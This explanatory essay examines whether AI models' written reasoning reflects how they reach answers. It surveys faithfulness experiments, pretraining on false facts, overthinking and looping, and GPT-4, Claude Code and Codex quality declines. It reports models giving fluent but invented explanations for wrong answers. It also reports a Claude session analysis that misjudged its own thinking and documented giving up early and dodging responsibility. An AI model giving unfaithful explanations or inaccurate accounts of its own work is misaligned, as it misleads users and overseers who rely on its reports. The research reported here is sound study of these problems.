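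Jo's first run had seemed to show a benefit from the thinking mode, with rates of wrong answers ranging from 45% to 95%. That run limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Jo read the responses and found that 31 of them had hit the limit mid-reasoning, before making a recommendation, so the scoring had not counted them as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Anyone comparing models by their written reasoning could make the same mistake, especially if one model writes more than the other.

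These answers don't fully support the title of Jo's paper. A model that is nearly always wrong may have settled on its answer before reasoning, or it may have reasoned badly each time. Jo tried to score whether answers came before reasoning, but left the scoring out because it failed its accuracy check. The evidence that the model settled on its answer first therefore comes from the model's internals.

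Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and asked it whether the model would recommend walking or driving. Just before the model wrote its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that walking was the default and that a few long traces overrode it late.

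At the start of the response, however, the figure was 6 out of 16 for the responses that ended in "walk". The difference from 4 out of 23 could easily be chance (by my calculation, p is about 0.15). So the oracle found signs that the model had committed to an answer before stating it, but no clear signs that it had done so before it began to reason. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. When Jo asked it an open-ended question about what answer the model would give, it was right for only 2 of 16 responses, even though the readings covered the answer itself.

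Probes that researchers train for a specific task give better evidence for early answers. Jo reports that Cox and colleagues (2026) could predict the final answer from a model's internal activity at the last token before its chain of thought. On most tasks their probe scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also changed the answer in more than half of cases by pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found. If an answer was predictable before the model wrote its steps, those steps can't have been the only source of the answer.

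### Changing the steps and watching the answer

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by altering them, since changing a step the model uses should change its answer. *Lie to Me* recounts how Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and reworded them. According to Jo, such tests showed that models often reach the same answer anyway.

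Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran a larger test on 13 models. They asked each model to finish a correct partial solution to a school maths problem, then an altered version of the same partial solution. They used 100 problems for each kind of change. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the given steps | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
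|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong result in one calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 35 | 7 |
| A switch to different units | 8.6 | 33 | 7 | 8 |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

(The losses from different units are partly a matter of scoring, since many of the questions don't specify which unit the answer should be in.)

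Skipping steps caused only a small loss, an average of 2.2 points, but the models were free to put the steps back. One problem asked how much weight John, who weighs 250 pounds, could put on a bench while staying 20% below its limit of 1,000 pounds. Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the first step, which gives 20% of the limit as 200 pounds, but cut the two subtractions after it and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". On problems like this, Claude Haiku 4.5 rebuilt the missing steps before answering, while Ministral 3B guessed. The average loss is therefore better evidence of how well models repair a gap than of whether they can do without the steps.

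Wrong numbers had clearer effects. In a problem about buttons, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini clearly used that number, since it halved 54 and answered 27, when the correct answer was 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash spotted a similar mistake, called it a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then got the right answer without saying what the mistake was. So when a model's answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have read them and corrected the mistake.

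The steps in this experiment came from a dataset, not from the models. A model might process its own steps differently, though there is no obvious reason why it would once they are part of its input.

Cutting a reasoning model's trace short does not always stop its reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) interrupted four reasoning models by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning block, which should make a model give its answer. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in the answer and then wrote the end marker again. QwQ-32B did this in 34% and 23% of cases under two methods of choosing where to interrupt, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did it in 16% and 28%. The other two models did it in less than 3% of cases.

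This never happened when a model ended its reasoning by itself. It became more common as the researchers removed more of the trace, rising to about 40% for the DeepSeek model on competition maths when they cut at least nine tenths. A researcher who cuts a trace and looks only at the final answer might conclude that the missing reasoning was unnecessary, when the model had done it elsewhere.

Koh and colleagues also suppressed most of this leftover reasoning by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. Correct answers fell from 91 to 79 on the 99 competition problems where the DeepSeek model had carried on reasoning, and from 37 to 30 on 44 easier school problems. The same change slightly raised accuracy on the problems where the model had stopped as intended, so it wasn't harmful in general, and the extra reasoning had apparently been useful.

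### Tasks that a model cannot do without steps

The case for trusting a model's written steps is strongest for hard problems. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so some problems need more sequential steps than it can complete before it starts its answer. To solve these, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it can't reach the answer any other way, the written steps help produce it.

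Most of the clearest failures above involve questions where the model didn't need written steps to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 internally, and the hint about the cosine gave it an answer to work toward. The car wash question needs no calculation, and a familiar rule about short distances suggests an answer. But Qwen3-8B did much worse on hard competition problems when Wu and colleagues left its reasoning block empty.

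Reasoning models also do better on tests of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That comparison used a single set of questions, and its only hints were about which answer the user preferred. Still, it is consistent with the results on ordinary questions, and the car wash experiment offers a little support, since nine of the ten correct recommendations came after thinking.

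However, a model may need to write tokens even when their meaning doesn't matter, as the small maze-solving models did. The meaning of the steps seemed to matter more for the pretrained model in that study. Showing that it matters for a particular answer would require changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes to match, as GPT-4o-mini's did with the buttons.

These findings give no reason to trust an explanation that a model writes after its answer, however hard the problem was, unless the system keeps the original reasoning. In that case, the model could reread the reasoning and summarize it accurately, but if the company hides the raw trace, the user can't check the summary. If a user asks for the steps before the answer, those steps will probably be more informative for a long calculation than for a question the model can answer immediately.

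## How well visible steps separate right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can be a useful warning sign even if it misdescribes how the model got its answer. This would be true if damaged models usually gave bad explanations, or if wrong answers usually came with bad steps.

### Damaged models that could explain their wrong answers

No published study seems to have asked models trained on junk posts how they reached answers they had already given. The closest experiment used false facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The texts imitated encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and other kinds of writing. The researchers varied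 the share of texts that contained the false version.

| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract reports a figure of over 55% for all doses from 50% up, but the detailed results support it only for the two highest doses. The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35% across doses. So as the dose rose, wrong answers mainly replaced right ones, and the models didn't become more hesitant.

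The researchers then gave saved copies of the models a question together with the model's own false answer, and asked for the reasoning behind it. This is almost exactly the popular test, and early copies did well on it. After 100 training steps, a 7B model trained only on false versions explained why 5 × 6 is 25: "you are essentially adding 5 to itself 6 times, which gives you 25". After 300 steps, it explained that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. (It has two.)

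A 3B model wrote that the Lusitania was a White Star liner that sank on its maiden voyage, killing more than 1,500 people. All of this is true of the Titanic, which was the right answer to the question. The model had apparently retained the facts about the Titanic but attached them to the wrong name, which may be why the explanation sounds so plausible. When asked to reason before answering, early copies of the model also wrote several steps that led to the false fact.

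Copies from later in training, typically after more than 1,000 of about 12,000 steps, still gave the false answers but could no longer explain them. When asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one 3B model wrote a request for tips on where to stay there during a long weekend. Another model just repeated "5 × 6 = 25".

The two stages are less clear-cut than this suggests. That last model had trained for only 300 steps, and after the same number of steps the 7B model with the highest dose still gave an explanation when asked about helium. The paper illustrates the stages with selected examples and doesn't report rates, so we can't calculate how often the popular test would have missed a damaged model.

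The collapse may also have little to do with false facts. The request for travel tips looks like the forum posts in the training text, and a model trained on true facts in the same styles might have written the same thing. Churina and colleagues trained a 3B control model on true versions, but compared it with the others on benchmarks, not on explanations.

One of those benchmarks is HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning. The control model had lost 15 to 17 points on it by the later checkpoints, although the researchers describe this decline as modest. The 3B models trained on false facts averaged 12 to 16 points below the original model, so the falsehoods did no obvious extra harm. The 7B models lost more, between 21 and 27 points, but there was no 7B control to compare them with. The 7B models' scores on a logic test rose from 47% to between 73% and 81%, which is hard to reconcile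 with a general loss of reasoning.

The early stage is more worrying for the claim that asking for steps reveals the loss of reasoning, because the model's answer is wrong but its explanation looks fine. In the late stage, asking for steps exposes the loss, but so do other requests. When asked for a plain yes or no, or for an answer in a fixed format, the models often produced long or garbled text.

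### Plausible explanations from models that nobody damaged

A model can defend a wrong answer even if it wasn't trained on false data. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a problem that most people can solve: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

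GPT-4 answered four versions of the problem, with different numbers, 60 times each. It was nearly always right on one version and nearly always wrong on another, although both need the same reasoning. Prompting it to think carefully didn't remove the difference. The models tested could also handle the parts of the problem separately, such as counting all the girls in the family.

When conventional models got the problem wrong, they were strongly overconfident and gave plausible-sounding explanations. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did better, but their accuracy still varied a lot between versions. These models are old, and newer ones may do well partly because the problem was in their training data. Llama 3.1 8B went from zero to strong performance on the problem after training on examples of it.

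Earlier work found that further training can weaken the link between a model's steps and its answers. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and maths questions. Only the maths examples included reasoning as well as answers. To test faithfulness, they cut off each model's reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and checked whether the answer changed.

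On average, the reasoning became less faithful after training, and all three models lost accuracy on school maths when they reasoned first. The effects were greater in smaller models. The training data consisted of ordinary questions with correct answers, so unfaithful reasoning does not by itself indicate junk data. Lobo and colleagues also noticed that the small model's written reasoning was often poor after training. A user might spot that, but detecting a loss of faithfulness alone would require an experiment like theirs.

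Making the steps more faithful can lower accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes training a model to write more faithful reasoning for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The reasoning became more faithful, but accuracy dropped by about 20%.

### How much missing steps should count against an answer

Users often want to know whether to trust a single answer. The junk-post study provides almost enough data to work this out for one model. After training on M1 junk alone, Llama3 8B got 57.2% of the harder science questions right when prompted to think step by step. Of 1,000 such answers, 428 would be wrong, and about 360 of those would contain no reasoning, since 84% of the model's wrong answers had none.

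Xing and colleagues did not report how many right answers lacked reasoning. If q is the share of the 572 right answers without reasoning, then

P(wrong | no reasoning) = 360 / (360 + 572q)

The table gives the result for several invented values of q, along with the chance that an answer with some reasoning is wrong.

| Right answers without reasoning (q) | Wrong, if there is no reasoning | Wrong, if there is some reasoning |
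|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 12% |
| 30% | 68% | 15% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% |
| 84% | 43% | 43% |

A user who didn't look at the reasoning would expect 43% of the answers to be wrong. If q is 10%, a missing chain of thought is a strong sign of an error. If q is 60%, it raises the chance of an error only from 43% to 51%. If q is 84%, the chance stays at 43%, because right and wrong answers lack reasoning equally often. A high q is quite plausible, since some of these questions need only recall and even the undamaged models often answered without reasoning. Labelling the right answers in the same way would measure q without any new training.

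The percentages would also change with the model. The M1 control model got only 27.9% of the questions wrong. If 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones lacked reasoning, an answer without reasoning would have a 73% chance of being wrong, not 86%.

The table covers only steps that a model writes before its answer, so its numbers don't apply to the explanations in the popular test.

### Right answers that needed no steps

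Other experiments suggest that the value of q depends heavily on the question. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, made reasoning models answer immediately and compared the results with their normal reasoning. VL-Rethinker and R1-VL can work with images, and the other two models handle the text-only tests. (The last column is explained below the next heading.)

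| Model and test | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, questions about diagrams (AI2D) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| R1-VL, maths with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |
| InternS1, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3, competition maths (AIME 2025) | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |

Without reasoning, VL-Rethinker lost only 1.2 points on the AI2D questions, so missing steps there would be little reason to doubt its answer. Qwen3 lost 33.3 points on the AIME problems. But both models were made to skip their reasoning. A model that skips it without being made to might do so mainly on questions it can answer anyway, in which case missing steps would be less reason for doubt than the table suggests.

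More reasoning may also hurt on some tasks. In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on logic problems that needed different numbers of inferences. On problems that needed more than two inferences, GPT-5 was less accurate when prompted to reason than when it answered directly. This result comes from a short student abstract, so it is only weak evidence against the common finding that reasoning helps on hard maths.

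A model can also give a right answer without steps because it remembers the question. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using copies of maths problems with different wording and numbers but the same structure and about the same difficulty. The researchers forced the models to answer without reasoning. A model that could do the sums internally should manage both sets equally well, while one that remembered the answers should do better on the originals.

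Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose developers confirm that they trained it on these problems, answered 49.3% of the original MATH problems but only 31.3% of the altered ones. Rewording the originals while keeping their numbers lowered the score to 43.1%, so most of the advantage remained. On GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the model's training data ended, the scores were nearly equal, at 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the altered copies.

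When the models could reason first, their results on the original and altered problems showed no statistically significant difference, so the written steps had hidden the memorisation. Even if the steps a user sees are correct, the answer may be right for a reason that won't help with the next problem.

### Reasoning that goes past the right answer

A model can reach the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning, so long reasoning doesn't guarantee a good answer. To measure how often this happens, Caldarella and colleagues split each reasoning trace at its line breaks. After each line, they added a phrase that made the model answer immediately. The best stopping point is the first line after which this answer was right.

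They call it harmful overthinking when a model reaches the right answer at some point but finishes with a wrong one. Its rate is

H = accuracy with the best stopping point − accuracy with normal reasoning

For InternS1 on the science questions, this difference is 84.7 − 64.4 = 20.3 points, so in about a fifth of cases the model could have given a right answer but gave a wrong one.

Nobody could achieve the higher scores in practice, because finding the best stopping point requires knowing the answer. Lucky guesses may also inflate them. A model that picked one of four options at random after each of ten lines would be right at least once with probability

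1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Real answers don't change this much from line to line, but a model can still score better on the test by changing its answer. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved cases, against 11% for multiple choice). But the two groups contained different questions, and the ones without options may have been harder. The AIME result is more convincing because AIME answers are hard to guess, and Qwen3 still went from the right answer to a wrong one in a third of cases. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few problems.

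If extra reasoning can do harm, it seems sensible to stop once the answer has settled. The researchers tried ending the reasoning when the answer had stayed the same for two or five lines in a row.

| When the reasoning ended | Accuracy | Average number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 66.5 | 17.2 |
| After five lines with the same answer | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| After two lines with the same answer | 63.2 | 5.1 |

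This saved a lot of text but slightly lowered accuracy, so an answer that stays the same for several lines isn't a reliable sign that the model should stop. The reported rate of harmful overthinking also rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-line rule, but the 18.4% figure seems too high. With normal reasoning, the models reached a right answer at some point in 66.5 + 10.1 = 76.6% of cases, and shortening the same traces can't increase this share. The rate with the five-line rule should therefore be at most 76.6 − 64.3 = 12.3%, unless the averages cover different questions.

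### Checking the steps themselves

Whether a model writes steps, whether those steps are valid, and whether it can give steps when asked are separate questions. The model that explained why 5 × 6 is 25 could supply steps on request, but they were invalid. A model that remembers the answer to a maths problem may write no steps but still be able to produce a valid solution afterwards. Some of the small maze-solving models from the earlier experiments wrote long traces that were never valid and still found the right path.

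Valid steps are better evidence than steps of unknown quality, but even a perfect check of the steps can miss wrong answers. Valmeekam and colleagues' main model for mazes without loops failed on about 20% of them, and about 8% of all its responses had a valid trace but a path that didn't match it. A maze without loops has only one direct route, so those paths were presumably wrong. If so, a check of the trace alone would have missed about 40% of the wrong answers. Comparing the final path with the trace would have caught them.

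Comparing the final answer with the steps is also useful for ordinary text. Caldarella and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase. In another case, a model calculated that 2x = 23° and concluded that x = 61°. A reader could catch either mistake without knowing the right answer.

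Other errors are harder to see. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then claimed that two were missing on the right and changed its total to five. Its arithmetic was correct, so only someone looking at the picture could tell that the count for the right side was wrong.

The researchers had another language model sort 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking by the main type of error. Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test. They made up at most 21% of cases, and less than 2% on AI2D. Most cases involved misread images or bad logic, such as conclusions that didn't follow. We don't know how accurate the sorting was, but a user who checks only the calculations would probably miss most of these mistakes.

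### Agreement between answers, and confidence

Asking the same question several times doesn't require the user to judge any steps. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that most of five attempts are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a single answer has a 70% chance of being right, taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 84%. If the chance is 30%, taking the majority answer lowers it to about 16%. Taking the majority therefore improves accuracy when a model makes occasional random mistakes, but reduces it when the model leans towards a wrong answer.

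Such a lean can be strong. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version of the Alice problem, so asking it again would rarely have produced the right answer. Getting the same wrong answer each time would have reassured the user, who might have been warned if the answers had varied. Rewording the question may not help either. Churina and colleagues trained a model to call a hockey puck a ball, and it did so in reply to both a direct question and a true-or-false one.

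Changing the numbers was more revealing, both for the Alice problem and for the memorised maths problems. A user could similarly choose numbers that make the answer obvious. If Alice has one brother and no sisters, her brother has one sister. A model that answers zero is probably failing to count Alice in the harder version too. A correct answer to the easy version is weaker evidence, since GPT-4 solved some versions reliably and failed others.

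Confidence has the same weakness as agreement, because a model can be confidently wrong. Churina and colleagues measured this inside a 3B model trained only on false facts. For each answer, they compared the scores that the model gave to the first token of the true and false versions. The difference between two such scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. By the end of training, the median difference was −9.75, so for a typical fact the false version was about

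e⁹·⁷⁵ ≈ 17,000

times as probable as the true one. A user watching for hesitation would have seen none.

This was an extreme case because the model was trained only on falsehoods about the facts in the test. Confidence could still help identify ordinary mistakes. But models without such training gave overconfident answers to the Alice problem, so a confident tone isn't enough reason to trust a good explanation.

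### Length and repetition

Comparing the length of two chatbots' reasoning does little to show which one to trust. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote 11.2 lines on average, less than half as many as VL-Rethinker. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 66.3% and 66.6%.

Within a single model, unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the answer is wrong. Caldarella and colleagues found that about 100 lines after a model first reached the right answer, the chance that it still had that answer had fallen to about 20%. The extra lines may not have caused the errors, though. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so traces that last another 100 lines probably come from questions the model was more likely to get wrong anyway.

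Repetition is a more specific symptom, and it was the most obvious one in the models trained on false facts. But models that nobody deliberately damaged also repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

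| Model | Looping responses at a temperature of zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped 51% of the time on the 20 hardest problems and 13% of the time on the 20 easiest. Given equal numbers of hard and easy problems, about 80% of its looping responses would come from the hard group. Looping in this model is therefore a decent sign that a problem is too hard for it, and so probably a reason to doubt the answer.

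Pipis and colleagues explain how difficulty can lead to loops. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the training text moves on to the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restates an earlier fact with probability p. If a model can't tell which of n possible steps is correct, training teaches it to divide the probability among them:

P(each possible next step) = (1 − p) / n

P(restating the earlier fact) = p

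With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each possible next step has a probability of 0.14, so restating the fact is the most probable choice. At a temperature of zero, the model restates it, which leaves the model in much the same position, so it restates the fact again. The researchers also found that each repetition makes the model more confident that the text will continue to repeat, so confidence can rise while the reasoning makes no progress.

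The evidence for this mechanism comes from small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, and real models may loop for other reasons too. Training on bad data could plausibly make the next step harder for a model to identify, but so could the model's small size or a difficult question. Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping without improving what the models had learned. A company could therefore make a chatbot repeat itself more or less often just by changing this setting.

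## Deployed chatbots that got worse, and how the decline was found

Poor training data could weaken a deployed chatbot's reasoning without anyone outside the company being able to prove it, because outsiders rarely know what text went into an update. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the causes of several declines in their products, and none was poor training data. These few incidents don't rule out such damage, but they show that many other things can make a chatbot seem worse.

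### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions OpenAI released in March and June. They asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. They also asked 500 questions about how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

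| Test | Version of GPT-4 | Score, answer only | Score, step by step | Characters per step-by-step reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | March | 59.6 | 84.0 | 638 |
| Primes | June | 51.0 | 51.1 | 4 |
| Happy numbers | March | 27.0 | 83.6 | 2,164 |
| Happy numbers | June | 32.0 | 35.2 | 10 |

(The answer-only scores for happy numbers follow from the gains that the paper reports.)

The June version ignored the request to think step by step and replied with little more than "[No]". It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which was right about half the time. (The paper adds up the same two figures to 99.7%, apparently by mistake.)

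The first version of the paper tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change in behaviour look like a loss of capability. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also noticed that the March version often listed every divisor it should try and then, without doing any division, declared that none worked. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, and that later training changes its behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability.

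The revised paper includes composites, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results are compatible because the composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, about 95% of which have such a factor. A program that tried only those small divisors and called everything else prime would score about 97% on the revised test but get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. So the March version could probably do some easy checks and answered the rest without really checking.

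The happy-number results support the distinction between behaviour and capability better than the prime-number results do. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the June version did slightly better than the March version, though the difference could be chance. The June version did worse only when the prompt asked for steps, which the March version wrote out and the June version did not. The published scores don't include a test that forced the June version to write the steps, which would have shown whether it still could.

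OpenAI denied degrading the model and did not publish a cause. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that later training changed the behaviour, this case comes closest to the damage claim, but nothing suggests the training examples were junk. The model also improved on some tasks, such as questions that combine several facts. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

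Asking for the steps before the answer revealed this change, because anyone with the March replies could see that the steps had gone, but it would not have revealed the cause. Asking for the steps after the answer is less promising. The March version of GPT-3.5, an older model, tended to write "No" first and then work through the divisors. In one example, the steps correctly showed that the number was prime, contradicting the answer it had already given. The June update largely fixed this by putting the steps first.

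### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude had become worse, while others noticed no change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

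The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To choose a token, the software first picks the most probable candidates, and the faulty code sometimes dropped the most probable one. Even if a model gave 408 the highest probability as the answer to 17 × 24, the software could have printed something else. The fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

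Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' reports led the company to investigate, and specific examples helped it separate the three faults.

Asking Claude for its steps could not have identified any of these faults. The model has no record of which server handled a message or which token the software dropped, and its explanation would have come through the same faulty system. Stray Thai characters were a much better clue, though they pointed to a software fault and gave no information about the model's reasoning.

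### Claude Code and Codex in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic attributed the decline to three separate product changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent | Users complained about a change it had announced |
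| A bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | More than a week of investigation |
| A new system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | It removed lines from the prompt and ran more tests |

The first change was the closest of the three to thought-skipping, because it made the model reason less before acting. A user could undo it by changing a setting, so the model clearly still had the ability to reason.

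The second case is the most interesting for the popular test of asking a model for its steps. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made an edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every turn after that. The model had less and less record of its reasons as the session continued. A user who asked "why did you do that?" might well have received a poor answer and correctly concluded that something was wrong. But the cause was a few lines of code, and a fluent model might equally have invented a reason.

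When Anthropic gave the newer Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes to review, along with the surrounding code, the model found this bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The review examined the program and did not use the model's account of its own thinking.

The third change added a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. One test later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With this instruction in place, a user who asked for steps might have received a thin explanation simply because the company had asked for brevity.

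Anthropic took weeks to give this account. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's executives had first defended the changes as improvements in speed and token use. Some users suspected that the company was rationing computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied degrading its models on purpose. Outsiders can't check this, so the list of causes rests largely on the company's word.

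Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, tried to measure the decline from her group's own records. She published an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The analysis counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

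The analysis also claimed that the model was thinking much less. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a Hacker News discussion, a commenter quoted the analysis as the work of Claude Opus 4.6 examining its own session logs. It ended with "Please give me back my ability to think." A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that a recent update had hidden the reasoning from the screen and the stored logs without reducing it. Claude may therefore have concluded that it was thinking less because the logs no longer showed its reasoning.

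He also confirmed two changes that did affect how long the model thought, one of them the lower default effort. A commenter who claimed to have written the report insisted that thinking had shrunk to about a tenth even at the highest setting, but Anthropic didn't confirm this in its later account. The count of early stops is more convincing than the model's diagnosis because it depends on what Claude did, whether or not its reasoning was visible.

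OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its programming tool. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that the complaints came from shifts in behaviour and several smaller issues, not a single large fault. In January 2026 a user, johnzfitch, reported another issue. He wrote in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he had reproduced the problem, run benchmarks and traced it to a security step that ran before the main program started. That step had been in releases since 1 October, a month before the Codex team published its findings. The model could not have reported this fault either, because the fault was in the program around the model.

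### Running the same questions on every version

Instead of asking a chatbot about itself, a tester can run a fixed set of questions with known answers on every version. The tester asks each question twice in separate conversations, once for the answer alone and once with the steps first. The settings, the wording and the limit on reply length must stay the same. The set also needs a mixture of correct answers, because if every number in a set of questions about primes is prime, a model that always guesses "prime" will get a perfect score.

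Comparing scores with and without a request for steps helps to show what changed. If only the step-by-step score falls and the replies get shorter, as with GPT-4 on happy numbers, the model has probably stopped writing steps. If the replies are as long as before but wrong more often, the steps may have got worse. A fall in both scores could come from poorer knowledge, a software fault or a change in how the model guesses. None of these patterns shows that the training data caused the decline.

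The number of questions depends on the size of the fall. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of catching a real one (the power). If the accuracy is p₁ before and p₂ after, and each version gets its own random questions, the number needed per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

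The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Llama's step-by-step scores in the first version of the junk-post study give two useful examples. Its score was 74.9% after control training and 57.2% after training on junk alone, so

n = 7.85 × (0.188 + 0.245) / 0.177² ≈ 110

With 20% junk, its score was 73.4%, and the same formula gives about 13,000 questions. The number is this high because the fall is about a twelfth as large, and the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall. GPT-4's fall on primes was so large that 28 questions per version would have been enough.

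For the same reason, some published comparisons are weak evidence. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take about 39,000 tasks per model.

Using the same questions for both versions lowers the number. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and with separate sets one version may get more of the easy ones by luck. With the same set, that luck cancels out and only the questions whose result changed matter. If b is the share that went from right to wrong and c is the share that went from wrong to right, then

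n ≈ 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

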